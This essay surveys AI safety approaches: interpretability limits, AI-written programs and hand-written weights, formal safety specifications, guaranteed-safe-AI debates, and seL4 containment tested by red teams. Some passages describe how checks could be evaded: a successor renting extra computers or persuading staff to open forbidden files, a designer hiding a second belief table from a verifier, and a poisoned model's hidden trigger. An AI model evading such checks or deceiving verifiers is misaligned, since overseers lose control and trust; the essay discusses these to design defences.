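Extracting a program from a whole language model in this way would require explaining all of it. This was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tried to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it necessary to monitor what happens inside them. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the leading teams therefore no longer prioritize a complete explanation, though their decisions don't show that one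 is impossible.

Many existing explanations also describe a substitute for the model. Researchers train a second network to imitate one layer using *features*, internal signals that are easier to label, then read those labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these labels are in five families of small language models. They recorded the 20 most active features for a sentence, then reworded the sentence. When they replaced one word with a synonym, about 11 to 18 of the 20 remained on average, depending on the model and the type of substitute network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 remained. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture.

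Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how well the substitute matches the model, using the kind of bound δ described above. They found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2, and larger ones in later layers. Retraining the substitute for one layer reduced the proved bound by about 90%. But they had to treat each layer separately, because current tools cannot propagate the bounds through the whole model.

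A plausible explanation can also be wrong from the start. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods for interpreting networks produce convincing explanations even when the weights are random and the network has learned nothing. An extracted program can be tested more strictly, because anyone can run it and compare its outputs with the network's.

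Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers no longer need substitutes, because they can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis and blames earlier failures on weak tools and flaws in the design of older networks. Researchers could understand almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model, but they could understand 99–100% after ordinary improvements to the design.

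Even if he is right, someone could understand a neuron without having a program for it. A label such as "responds to cat faces" roughly describes the neuron's role, but a program needs a rule that gives the right response to every image. The only exact rule available is the arithmetic of the earlier layers, and copying that into Python would again produce a file with billions of readable but unexplained lines.

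## Can an AI write a program that does a network's job?

Extraction needs a trained network to copy. An AI that programs well could write the program without one, using a description of the task and feedback on its attempts. In 2026 several groups tried this on games and simulated machines, and some of the programs did better than networks.

### Games and simulated machines

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google language model, write Python programs that play text games. They began with programs that only block illegal moves, which had caused 78% of this model's losses in a chess competition. In a more ambitious version, the program chooses every move and no language model runs during play. Gemini writes a program, sees its errors and its score, and revises it. A search procedure keeps the earlier versions and decides which one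 to revise next. It gives a version a score of

0 if it makes an illegal move, and 0.5 + 0.5 × reward otherwise,

where the reward is between 0 and 1. A program that plays legally and loses therefore still ranks above one that breaks the rules.

On 16 one-player games, including blackjack and the number puzzle 2048, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, while GPT-5.2 earned 0.844 playing the games directly at its high reasoning setting. The programs won three of the games, lost five and tied eight, so their higher average comes from large margins in a few games. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times, while Gemini had up to 256 attempts at improving each program. The programs have a clearer advantage in cost, as running them costs almost nothing and the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. Lou and colleagues left out two-player games, where a good program usually has to search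 through the opponent's possible replies.

Familiar games may also appear in a model's training data. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) avoided this by testing models on 20 invented games that were never published. The models received each game's source code, but not the test levels, and had to write a program that could play those levels. The four strongest models' programs solved 97–100% of the test episodes. However, the source code gave the models an exact description of the rules, which few tasks outside games provide.

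*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft, and compared it with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. The program succeeded in 70% of attempts, against 60% for the network, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214) because it was less consistent. It treats high, middle and low altitudes separately. Near the ground, it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than a fixed speed. Anyone can confirm that by reading the code, but proving that the craft lands safely would also require the simulator's physics.

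In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for six Atari games and revised them after watching them play. One Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, so it kept arriving late, and it lost by 8 points. The next version aimed for

ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed,

which is roughly where the ball would be five steps later, and won by 18. The best programs outscored a network that PPO had trained for 20 million steps in three of the six games. These are the best single scores from each run, which favours erratic programs.

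Programs did worse at finely graded control. Gemini 3 Pro's programs matched or beat the best trained network in 15 of the 19 environments that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) tested in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, including insulin dosing and merging traffic. They fell behind on simulated robots that need a continuously adjusted force at every joint. Ahmed and colleagues got useful results on similar robots by dividing the work. The language model wrote short formulas for meaningful quantities such as posture and forward speed, and a random search found the numbers for combining them:

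forces = W · φ(o, t).

Here φ(o, t) is the list of quantities computed from the observation o at time t, and W is a table of fitted numbers. One simulated runner covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps. A reader can understand each formula in φ, but the values in W were chosen because they scored well, like the weights of a trained network.

### Weights that an AI wrote by hand

An AI can also write a network's weights itself. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks without training anything or testing the networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. In a miniature version of Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and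 307, compared with 517 for the MIT group's network. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions that Goworek and colleagues had made up, so it was not recalling an existing network.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a network that plays Breakout, along with the game's rules, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running it. They finished in about four and six minutes. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Training makes nearly all of a network's weights nonzero, but Astra used only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The two models also explained the network in the same way: two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there regardless of the bricks.

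Trained networks are much harder to read. Nazmus Sakib Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, showed Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. Opus mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that classifies animal photographs, and labelled an output associated with trees as "frog". The comparison is uneven, because in this test Opus had neither Python nor a description of the task. But Goworek and colleagues also found limits when they asked Astra which of two small language models had been poisoned. When the model had been poisoned throughout its training, Astra chose correctly in all ten runs but never found the word that triggered the bad behaviour.

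The Breakout network is legible because Astra decided what each unit should do before choosing its weights, so a reader has a plan to recover. Lehmann found the same pattern when models designed their own networks for his unpublished games. In these networks, which he calls "programs in network form", 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. A program can also be illegible, for example when someone copies a trained network's arithmetic into Python. Legibility therefore depends much more on how a system is designed than on whether it is stored as code or weights. A rule that every successor must be source code would allow some illegible systems and forbid some legible ones.

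An AI still has little reason to write a network's weights when a program can do the same job. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested was better at writing programs than networks. In Lehmann's games, the networks solved 79% of episodes, while programs with the same limits on loops and computation solved 91%.

Astra did much worse at recognising handwritten digits, where it had no winning strategy to write down. It wrote detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Training the same kind of network on 60,000 images gave 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%. Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

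### Recognising a flower

Segerie and Gédéon, who proposed constructability, had run into a similar difficulty with photographs in 2024. They wanted a flower recogniser that worked from parts people could name, such as petals and a central disk, which together form a flower head. An existing network, Segment Anything, divided each photograph into regions, and very small trained networks then detected the individual parts. The flower-head detector reached 85% accuracy.

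The full recogniser reached 76% accuracy on a set in which half the pictures showed flowers, though a comment on the post quotes an earlier figure of 79%. A single small network trained in the ordinary way reached 92%, so the version with named parts made three times as many mistakes. The parts were also trained networks, so the prototype shows how much accuracy was lost by dividing the task, but not whether anyone could write the petal detector as code.

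Writing such detectors without training seems very hard. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), Opus 5.5 tried to write classifiers for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They reached 21–28% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and over 95% for trained networks. The paper's explanation is that a language model can state what a word means, but the value of a filter at one pixel has no meaning to state. *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026) compares written and trained filters on one set of medical images. Opus filled four of the ten available filters with edge detectors and left the other six empty, while training produced smooth mixtures that match no textbook pattern.

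An AI can do better if it writes the detectors and lets an algorithm fit the rest to data. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), a language model wrote hundreds of Python functions that each measure one thing about an input. To separate 5s from 8s, for example, one function counts the loose ends of strokes, which a 5 has but an 8 normally doesn't. It finds them by looking for ink pixels with only one ink neighbour. A standard algorithm then built 500 decision trees from the functions' measurements.

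The system recognised 96.9% of handwritten digits, close to the 98.7% achieved by ResNet-50, a well-known image network. But decision trees using only the raw pixels reached 95.6%, so the functions added little on this easy task.

### How Stockfish lost its hand-written evaluation

Chess looks more promising, because a program without a network has played it at a superhuman level. Segerie and Gédéon's main example is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. It searches through moves and replies, scores each position it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Until 2020, a hand-written formula calculated these scores from concepts chess experts use, such as the value of the remaining pieces. The developers tested changes in large numbers of games. According to Segerie and Gédéon, the engine gained more than 700 points on the Elo rating scale while its code stayed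 about the same length. A player with a 100-point Elo lead is expected to score about 64% against an opponent.

In August 2020 the developers added a small network to score positions instead of the hand-written formula. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they had trained it on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the formula, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

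The formula stayed in the code for three more years. When the developers removed it in August 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, which corresponds to scoring 19% against it. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula. The network has continued to improve. Stockfish 19, released in 2026 with a new network design, gained up to 44 points over version 18.

The current version of Stockfish is still partly an explicit program, because its search is ordinary code. Older versions are also evidence that readable code can play chess better than any person. But the developers had both kinds of evaluation in the same engine and could compare them reliably, and they removed the readable one. In a forum discussion, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one contributor objected that the terms of the classical evaluation had matched ideas in traditional strategy books,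 so a person could learn from them.

The hand-written formula was readable, but nobody had proved that its scores were right. One could prove that the search considers only legal moves and finds the best one according to the scores. A position's true value is defined exactly as the result if both sides play perfectly, but no computer can come close to calculating it for most positions. The developers could only test whether a change won more games, whichever kind of evaluation they used.

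### Why perception and language resist short programs

A short program can solve some tasks even when the examples seem to have no pattern. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a run in which GPT-5 received 100 numbers of 100 digits each, labeled according to a hidden rule. It tried rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then settled on the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. Both a prime number and a sorted list can be defined in one line.

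A flower has no similar definition in terms of pixels. A picture may show one of thousands of species, from behind, in shadow or half hidden by a leaf. A programmer can add a rule for each case, but each rule has exceptions, and a small number of rules may never cover every case. Training a network instead adjusts many numbers to fit many examples, and nobody has to name the patterns.

Language has the same problem, as Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had Opus 5.5 write the weights of small transformers for 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication, and every model answered all 2,000 hidden test questions correctly. For the greatest common divisor of A and B, the model repeatedly replaces the pair with

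|A − B| and min(A, B)

until one of them is 0. These models were so orderly that another session of Opus could rebuild each one, with the same perfect score, from a description of at most 200 words.

The models for language were much cruder. The best one for judging whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after a negation. That rule would probably wrongly count "I can't recommend it highly enough" as negative. For deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the written models did worse than always giving the more common answer.

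Segerie and Gédéon do not expect a short program for general intelligence either. Even if an AI could write the 100 million lines they imagined, most of those lines would describe the world, and a proof about a program doesn't normally establish that such descriptions are accurate.

### Proved code and unproved contents

Suppose a successor consists of ten million rules and a small program that applies them. Given a photograph, the program finds every rule whose condition holds, adds up the rules' votes and returns the answer with the most votes. People could fully verify the small program by proving that it always finishes, finds every matching rule and adds the votes correctly, whatever rules it is given.

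The proof holds for any set of rules, and would still hold if someone reversed every one, so it cannot show that the actual rules are right. If one rule is "a green background is evidence for a land bird", the program will apply it exactly as written.

Poesia and Sampaio encountered nearly this rule in a system they built from Python functions and decision trees to tell land birds from water birds. They used a collection of images in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. The system correctly classified every land bird in front of land, but only 84% of those in front of water. When they examined one mistake, they found that two of the three functions that had influenced it most were measuring green vegetation, according to the functions' own descriptions. A proof of the code would not have caught this fault, but the readable descriptions quickly revealed it.

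Inspecting a whole system is harder than explaining one mistake. Poesia and Sampaio's chess models used up to 50,000 lines of generated code, and their trees combined the results in ways nobody wrote. A reviewer might approve every function and still miss what the combination does.

CompCert and seL4 contain very little of this kind of knowledge, which is one reason their proofs establish so much. People could check some of a general AI system's contents, such as its list of maximum drug doses, against a published reference. A rule for recognising sarcasm has no such reference, so people would have to test it on examples, as they test a network.

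### What better AI programmers could change

All of these attempts depend on how well current models write code, which has improved quickly. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, wrote mostly weak game-playing programs. By July 2026, a program by Claude Opus 5 scored 580 on Breakout. In Poesia and Sampaio's chess experiment, the best system with functions written by GPT-4o mini chose the same move as Stockfish 17% of the time. The best system with functions by the newer GPT-5 mini did so 33.5% of the time, slightly more often than a transformer trained on 250 times as many positions (30.3%).

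But with ten times more data again, the same kind of transformer reached 58.5%, while the decision trees barely improved with more than 200,000 positions. Poesia and Sampaio suggest a possible reason, which is that each of their functions works directly from the board and can't build on another's result, whereas each layer of a deep network builds on the one before. A better programmer, human or AI, could write functions that build on each other, so this limit may not last.

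There has been less progress on images so far. Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model than Opus 5.5, raised the accuracy of one hand-written CIFAR-10 network only from about 25% to 29%. This is weak evidence about what AI programmers could eventually achieve, because the models were writing weights without training images. With millions of images and a large budget, an AI could write many thousands of detectors, test them all and keep the ones that help. It might come much closer to a trained network, but it would be choosing rules by their scores, much as weights are chosen in training. Each rule might be readable, but the AI could keep it without anyone, including the AI, knowing why it worked or when it would fail.

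## Can anyone state what a successor must never do?

Even if an AI could write its successor as an explicit program, and AI agents could easily prove any true statement about it, people would still have to decide which statements to prove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a separate research area from building a system that meets a specification and from verifying that it does. Prohibitions are a natural place to start, because it is usually easier to say what a system must never do than to define everything it should do well.

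### Six prohibitions, from easy to hard

| The successor must never | Formal statement | What a proof has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Touch memory outside its own | Every address it reads or writes lies in a given range | The processor works as described |
| Use too much time or memory | On inputs up to a given size, it takes at most T steps and M bytes | Each step takes a known time, and the program can't obtain resources elsewhere |
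| Open a forbidden file | Every file it opens is on a list | The model includes every way of reaching a file |
| Leak a secret | Changing only the secret never changes what outsiders observe | The model includes everything outsiders can observe |
| Report dishonestly | Exists for claims about the computer's own records, but not for claims in general | The records are accurate |
| Cause serious harm | Exists only for narrow kinds of harm | A definition of harm, and a model of how the world responds |

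People have already proved the first two kinds of property for practical software. Manheim points out in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that proofs about microkernels can rule out memory overflows and deadlocks and give a firm limit on running time. For insertion sort, a limit is easy to calculate. Putting an item into a list of k items takes at most k comparisons, so sorting n items takes at most

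0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons, or 499,500 for a list of 1,000. To convert this into seconds, one also has to know the slowest time a comparison can take on the real processor. The limit also covers only the computer in the model. A successor that rented a second computer could stay within it.

Rules about files have a similar weakness. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a guarantee about an agent's actions that holds only if every external effect passes through a verified boundary. The guarantee covers only properties of the actions that the model describes. A successor allowed to send email could obey a rule about opening files and still persuade an employee to open one for it.

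Secrecy is harder to state because it compares two runs of a program. Let O(p, s) be everything an outsider observes when the program receives the public input p and the secret s. The simplest rule is

O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for every p, s and s′.

This rule would forbid every login program, since the response to a guessed password depends on whether the guess is right. The designer therefore has to say which facts about the secret the program may reveal. If f(s) stands for those facts, the rule applies only when f(s) = f(s′). A harmless-looking choice of f can reveal too much. For example, if a payroll program may publish the average salary of two employees, each can work out the other's. The observations must also include timing, which the model behind seL4's confidentiality proof left out.

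### Honest reports

If a successor reports that all 312 tests passed, it is describing records on its own computer, so a specification can require that it print this sentence only if the log contains 312 passes and no failures. A report that a bridge is safe is different, because its truth depends on the condition of the steel.

One could instead require the successor never to say anything it believes is false. But Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that verifying a rule about an AI's beliefs requires a reliable way to extract them, which is difficult for a black-box model.

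An explicit program could make this easier. Suppose its designer gives it a table B that assigns a probability to each claim, and the program may assert a claim only if B gives it at least 0.95. This is easy to prove, but a deceptive designer could hide a second, more accurate table elsewhere in the program and use that one for planning. To rule this out, the specification can require

plan(B, g, m) = plan(B, g, m′),

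where g is the program's goal and m and m′ are any two contents of the rest of its memory. This has the same form as the rule about secrets, and it means that the planner can use no information about the world except what is in B. Nobody could write this rule for a typical trained network, because nobody knows which of its numbers play the role of B.

The rule still doesn't guarantee honesty, because a program can mislead people with true statements. The designer could also store the real estimates in B under misleading labels, since the proof doesn't establish that the entry labelled "the bridge is safe" refers to a bridge.

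### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Whether an action causes harm depends on what happens after the program has produced its output. Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, therefore propose a framework with three components, which they call guaranteed safe AI:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* says which of those effects are acceptable.
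- A *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The paper ranks possible versions of each component from weakest to strongest. The lowest level for specifications is having none, and the next is a group of human judges who follow their intuitions. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties rank in the middle, and the strongest specification would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for people to read.

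The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British government research programme that Dalrymple founded, gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. In symbols, this could be

P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε.

Even with a perfect definition of harm, this formula might not be what people want. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying without treatment, it allows a treatment with a 10% risk of death, even if the AI knows of another with a 2% risk.

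No one has a perfect definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention theoretical proposals for defining harm and causation, but they consider harm a vague concept with disputed cases. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient and what they do next.

They also consider specifications that use a neural network to recognise a concept nobody can define. A successor could then be a fully verified program, but the proof would show only that it never does anything the network classifies as harmful. This would be risky if the successor searched through many plans. If the network missed one in 10,000 harmful plans and the successor considered a million of them, about 100 would pass. The successor might also prefer these plans if they scored well on its other goals.

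AI systems might help people write better specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. But they often get the meaning wrong, as they did with the contest problems. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports on translations from plain language into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. More than 90% followed PDDL's grammar, but only 24.8–34.2% had the right meaning. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that writing specifications for overseeing AI is not yet a mature engineering discipline.

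### Three objections to proofs about the world

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them was Andrew Dickson, who had published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in 2024. Dickson's main objections were these:

- A proof concerns a model, not the world. Engineers verified some properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed.
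- Nobody has sufficiently detailed models of people or biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.
- A valid proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine on the table matches its description. Someone would have to inspect the hardware, and go on inspecting it. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't check which program is answering them.

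The framework's supporters accept the first objection but think that an imperfect model can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. They suggest approving a system for a limited time, monitoring whether the world behaves as predicted, and switching to a simpler backup if it doesn't. But someone has to estimate ε from experience, because no proof within the model can show how often the model is wrong.

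Omohundro replied that a proof often doesn't need a detailed simulation. His example was a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and an energy of half a joule, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of the resting point forever. Nobody has to calculate where it will be at any particular moment.

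Ammann similarly argues that a model can account for uncertainty by being accurate without being exact, for instance by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The same approach can work for people, since a model can use a limit on walking speed to bound where someone will be without modelling how they think. If someone is five metres from a stationary robot and can walk at most two metres per second, they will still be at least three metres away after one second.

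This answer works well for robots but poorly for advice. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build such a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model allows a listener to react to a sentence in any way, some of those reactions will be harmful, and only a successor that never speaks will pass. A useful model would have to rule out some reactions, but nobody knows a limit on persuasion comparable to the limit on walking speed.

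Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out dangerous, complicated plans reliably only if sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a model accurate enough for an attack may not be accurate enough for a safety proof. An attacker only has to predict the results of one plan and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the successor might do. The attacker's model could also be a network that nobody can audit.

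### Changing the property instead of modelling biology

One of Dickson's examples was a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Such a proof would seem to require predicting what each sequence does in a human body. Omohundro answered that he had something simpler in mind, which was a machine that makes a sequence only if a biosafety authority has signed it:

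if the machine makes x, then x has a valid signature.

Proving this requires cryptography and a description of the machine, but no biology. The rule avoids the second objection because people decide which sequences are harmful. They can still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, and the rule has no effect on machines without the check.

The third objection applies to this machine too, because someone could replace the part that checks signatures. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This would help after the machine leaves the factory, but somebody would still have to confirm that the factory built what the proof describes. In the 2026 programme plan, Ammann still lists how an outside party can know that a proof is about the system in question as an open problem.

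Omohundro also compared the proposal with bridge building. Engineers have no perfect model of a bridge, but they follow design rules, and most bridges last a long time. An AI could prove that its design follows the same rules. One critic answered that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. An untrustworthy author could likewise prove that a design meets its specification and still do harm in any way the specification does not mention. Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, which is why he wants stricter ones.

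### A car that doesn't cause crashes

Manheim defends a narrower claim, about self-driving cars. Even a simple rule for cars needs careful wording. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone states the context and the assumptions. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v, and the one in front brakes. The car behind reacts after a time r and then slows at a rate of at least b, while the front car can slow at a rate of at most c, which is greater than b. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

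vr + v²/(2b) − v²/(2c).

At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, b = 6 and c = 8 (in metres per second squared), the gap is about 49 metres. On a wet road with b = 3 and c = 4, it is about 68 metres. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops instantly, the gap would have to be 105 metres even on a dry road. The proof is correct in all three cases, but the gap it gives protects the passengers only if the braking assumptions are true.

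Manheim relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes a more complete version of this calculation. According to *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, it has been proved that a car that follows these rules will not cause a crash if its sensors are right and other road users obey the law, though another driver can still hit it. Engineers would test the sensors to estimate how often they fail and build in spares, as they do for other hardware.

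This example deals well with the first two objections. It states its assumptions about the world openly and needs limits on speed and braking, but no model of what other drivers think. It doesn't provide a way to check that the car on the road matches the one in the proof. It also depends on traffic law, which already assigns responsibility for most collisions. Manheim suggests using existing law in other areas too. For example, it is illegal for people to help with a biological attack, and a formal rule for AI could be deliberately too strict, blocking many harmless requests to avoid allowing a harmful one. But he thinks people would first have to develop new definitions of safety for risks from an AI acting on its own.

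Ammann's programme has also moved towards properties that are easier to state, with its first applications in cybersecurity. Ammann thinks a timely international agreement to require such checks for powerful AI is less likely than it was when the programme began. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that securing only what people can formally define would still greatly reduce the ways AI agents could exploit a system.

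### A theorem about safety, trust and general intelligence

One recent result might seem to show that the whole effort is hopeless. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on how they define them:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
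- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for some task if, whenever a human can provably solve a case of the task, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Suppose the task is to decide whether programs always finish, and let A be an AI system that always gives some answer. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that asks A about G itself:

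1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers "yes", run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore never answers "yes", so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can't answer "yes" without making the answer false. A human can solve a case that A can't, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

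The theorem doesn't show that a capable AI must be harmful. Under its definition, a system that controls weapons but never makes claims would be safe, while a harmless chatbot that got one date wrong would not. A later version of the paper replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version about harm, but it concerns whether A can recognise harmful programs, not whether A is harmful.

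The theorem also provides only one specially built program for each system, so it doesn't show that A fails on many ordinary problems. A new system could handle G correctly, but someone could then build another program around that system. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better in general. The human proof uses A's safety as a premise, and A can't act on the same premise without giving a false answer. This resembles the Löbian obstacle, in which a system can't prove that its own reasoning is reliable.

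The result still holds in a different form with a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program that people can briefly prove will not finish within T steps, but A needs almost T steps to reach the same conclusion. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't stop people from verifying a successor that comes with its own proof, and it gives no reason to prefer either programs or networks.

### What separate parts can add

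The hardest properties to state concern what happens outside the computer. If a successor tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, the advice has the same effect whether an explicit program or a neural network produced it. People need a good definition of harmful advice to prove that either kind of system is harmless.

Explicit programs keep an advantage inside the system because, as with the insertion step in the sorting function, each part can have its own specification. A program that gives medical advice could have separate parts with these properties:

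- It reads only the records of the patient it is advising.
- It converts units of weight and volume correctly.
- It never recommends more than the maximum dose in an approved table.
- It asks a doctor whenever two records disagree about an allergy.

A simple check on the output could enforce the dose limit for a network too. The other rules concern steps before the answer, which a trained network may not keep separate. Each proof rules out one way of harming a patient, but together they don't prove that the advice is good, since a program could follow all four rules and still misdiagnose the illness.

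Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even though they can't define correct object recognition for its vision system. Writing the vision system as a program wouldn't supply the missing definition. Some researchers are trying to derive what each part must guarantee from the requirement for the whole car.

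Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a readable model of the world may be easier to write than a readable program that acts well in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. If this is true of other tasks, people could write the model and the safety checks as explicit programs and leave the successor as a network.

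## Is it enough to verify the program around a network?

If a successor is a neural network, its designer can still verify an explicit program that surrounds it. That program could confine the network, override its dangerous decisions, or check its answers before anyone uses them. The proofs about the program hold whatever the network does, so they don't get harder as the network grows.

### The helicopter trials

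DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) by having professional hackers attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the hackers broke into the original software within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

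The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The mission computer's software was originally one large application on Linux, so a bug in any part of it exposed the rest. From the mission computer, the Red Team easily reached the flight computer, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software as separate components on seL4, with help from the verification researchers. The camera software still ran on an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux, but it could only send messages to another component, which checked them. The code that received commands from the ground ran outside that copy of Linux.

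Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the Red Team had six weeks to attack the new version, with all the source code and documentation, and could not break in remotely. DARPA also gave the team full control of the Linux component, as if it had already taken over the camera software, but the team still could not break out of that component or disturb the flight. On a small quadcopter with a similar design, the Red Team destroyed the vision software in mid-air without affecting anything the quadcopter needed to fly.

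In February 2017 the helicopter itself flew during a cyberattack, with a safety pilot on board. An infected USB device was meant to spread a virus, and malicious camera software was meant to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed, and the pilot never touched the controls.

The Red Team's failure is weak evidence that a more capable attacker would also fail. The isolation theorems are stronger evidence, because they cover anything a component might do except leak information through timing. But the engineers did not prove that the whole helicopter was secure. Its flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, and they argued only informally that isolation made the aircraft secure. Cofer and colleagues also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including a command to crash the helicopter.

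In the trials, the engineers could take away nearly all of the camera software's permissions and lose very little, because a helicopter can fly without its camera. But people would want a successor to do important work, so they would have to give it permissions that matter.

### AI agents on the same kernel

Alhindi (2026) tried this in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, using a team of five AI agents that pays a firm's suppliers. Each agent and each tool runs in its own component. An agent can use a tool only if it holds a *capability* for that tool, a permission that programs cannot forge. The email agent has a capability for the inbox but none for the bank, so it cannot carry out an emailed instruction to pay someone. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both.

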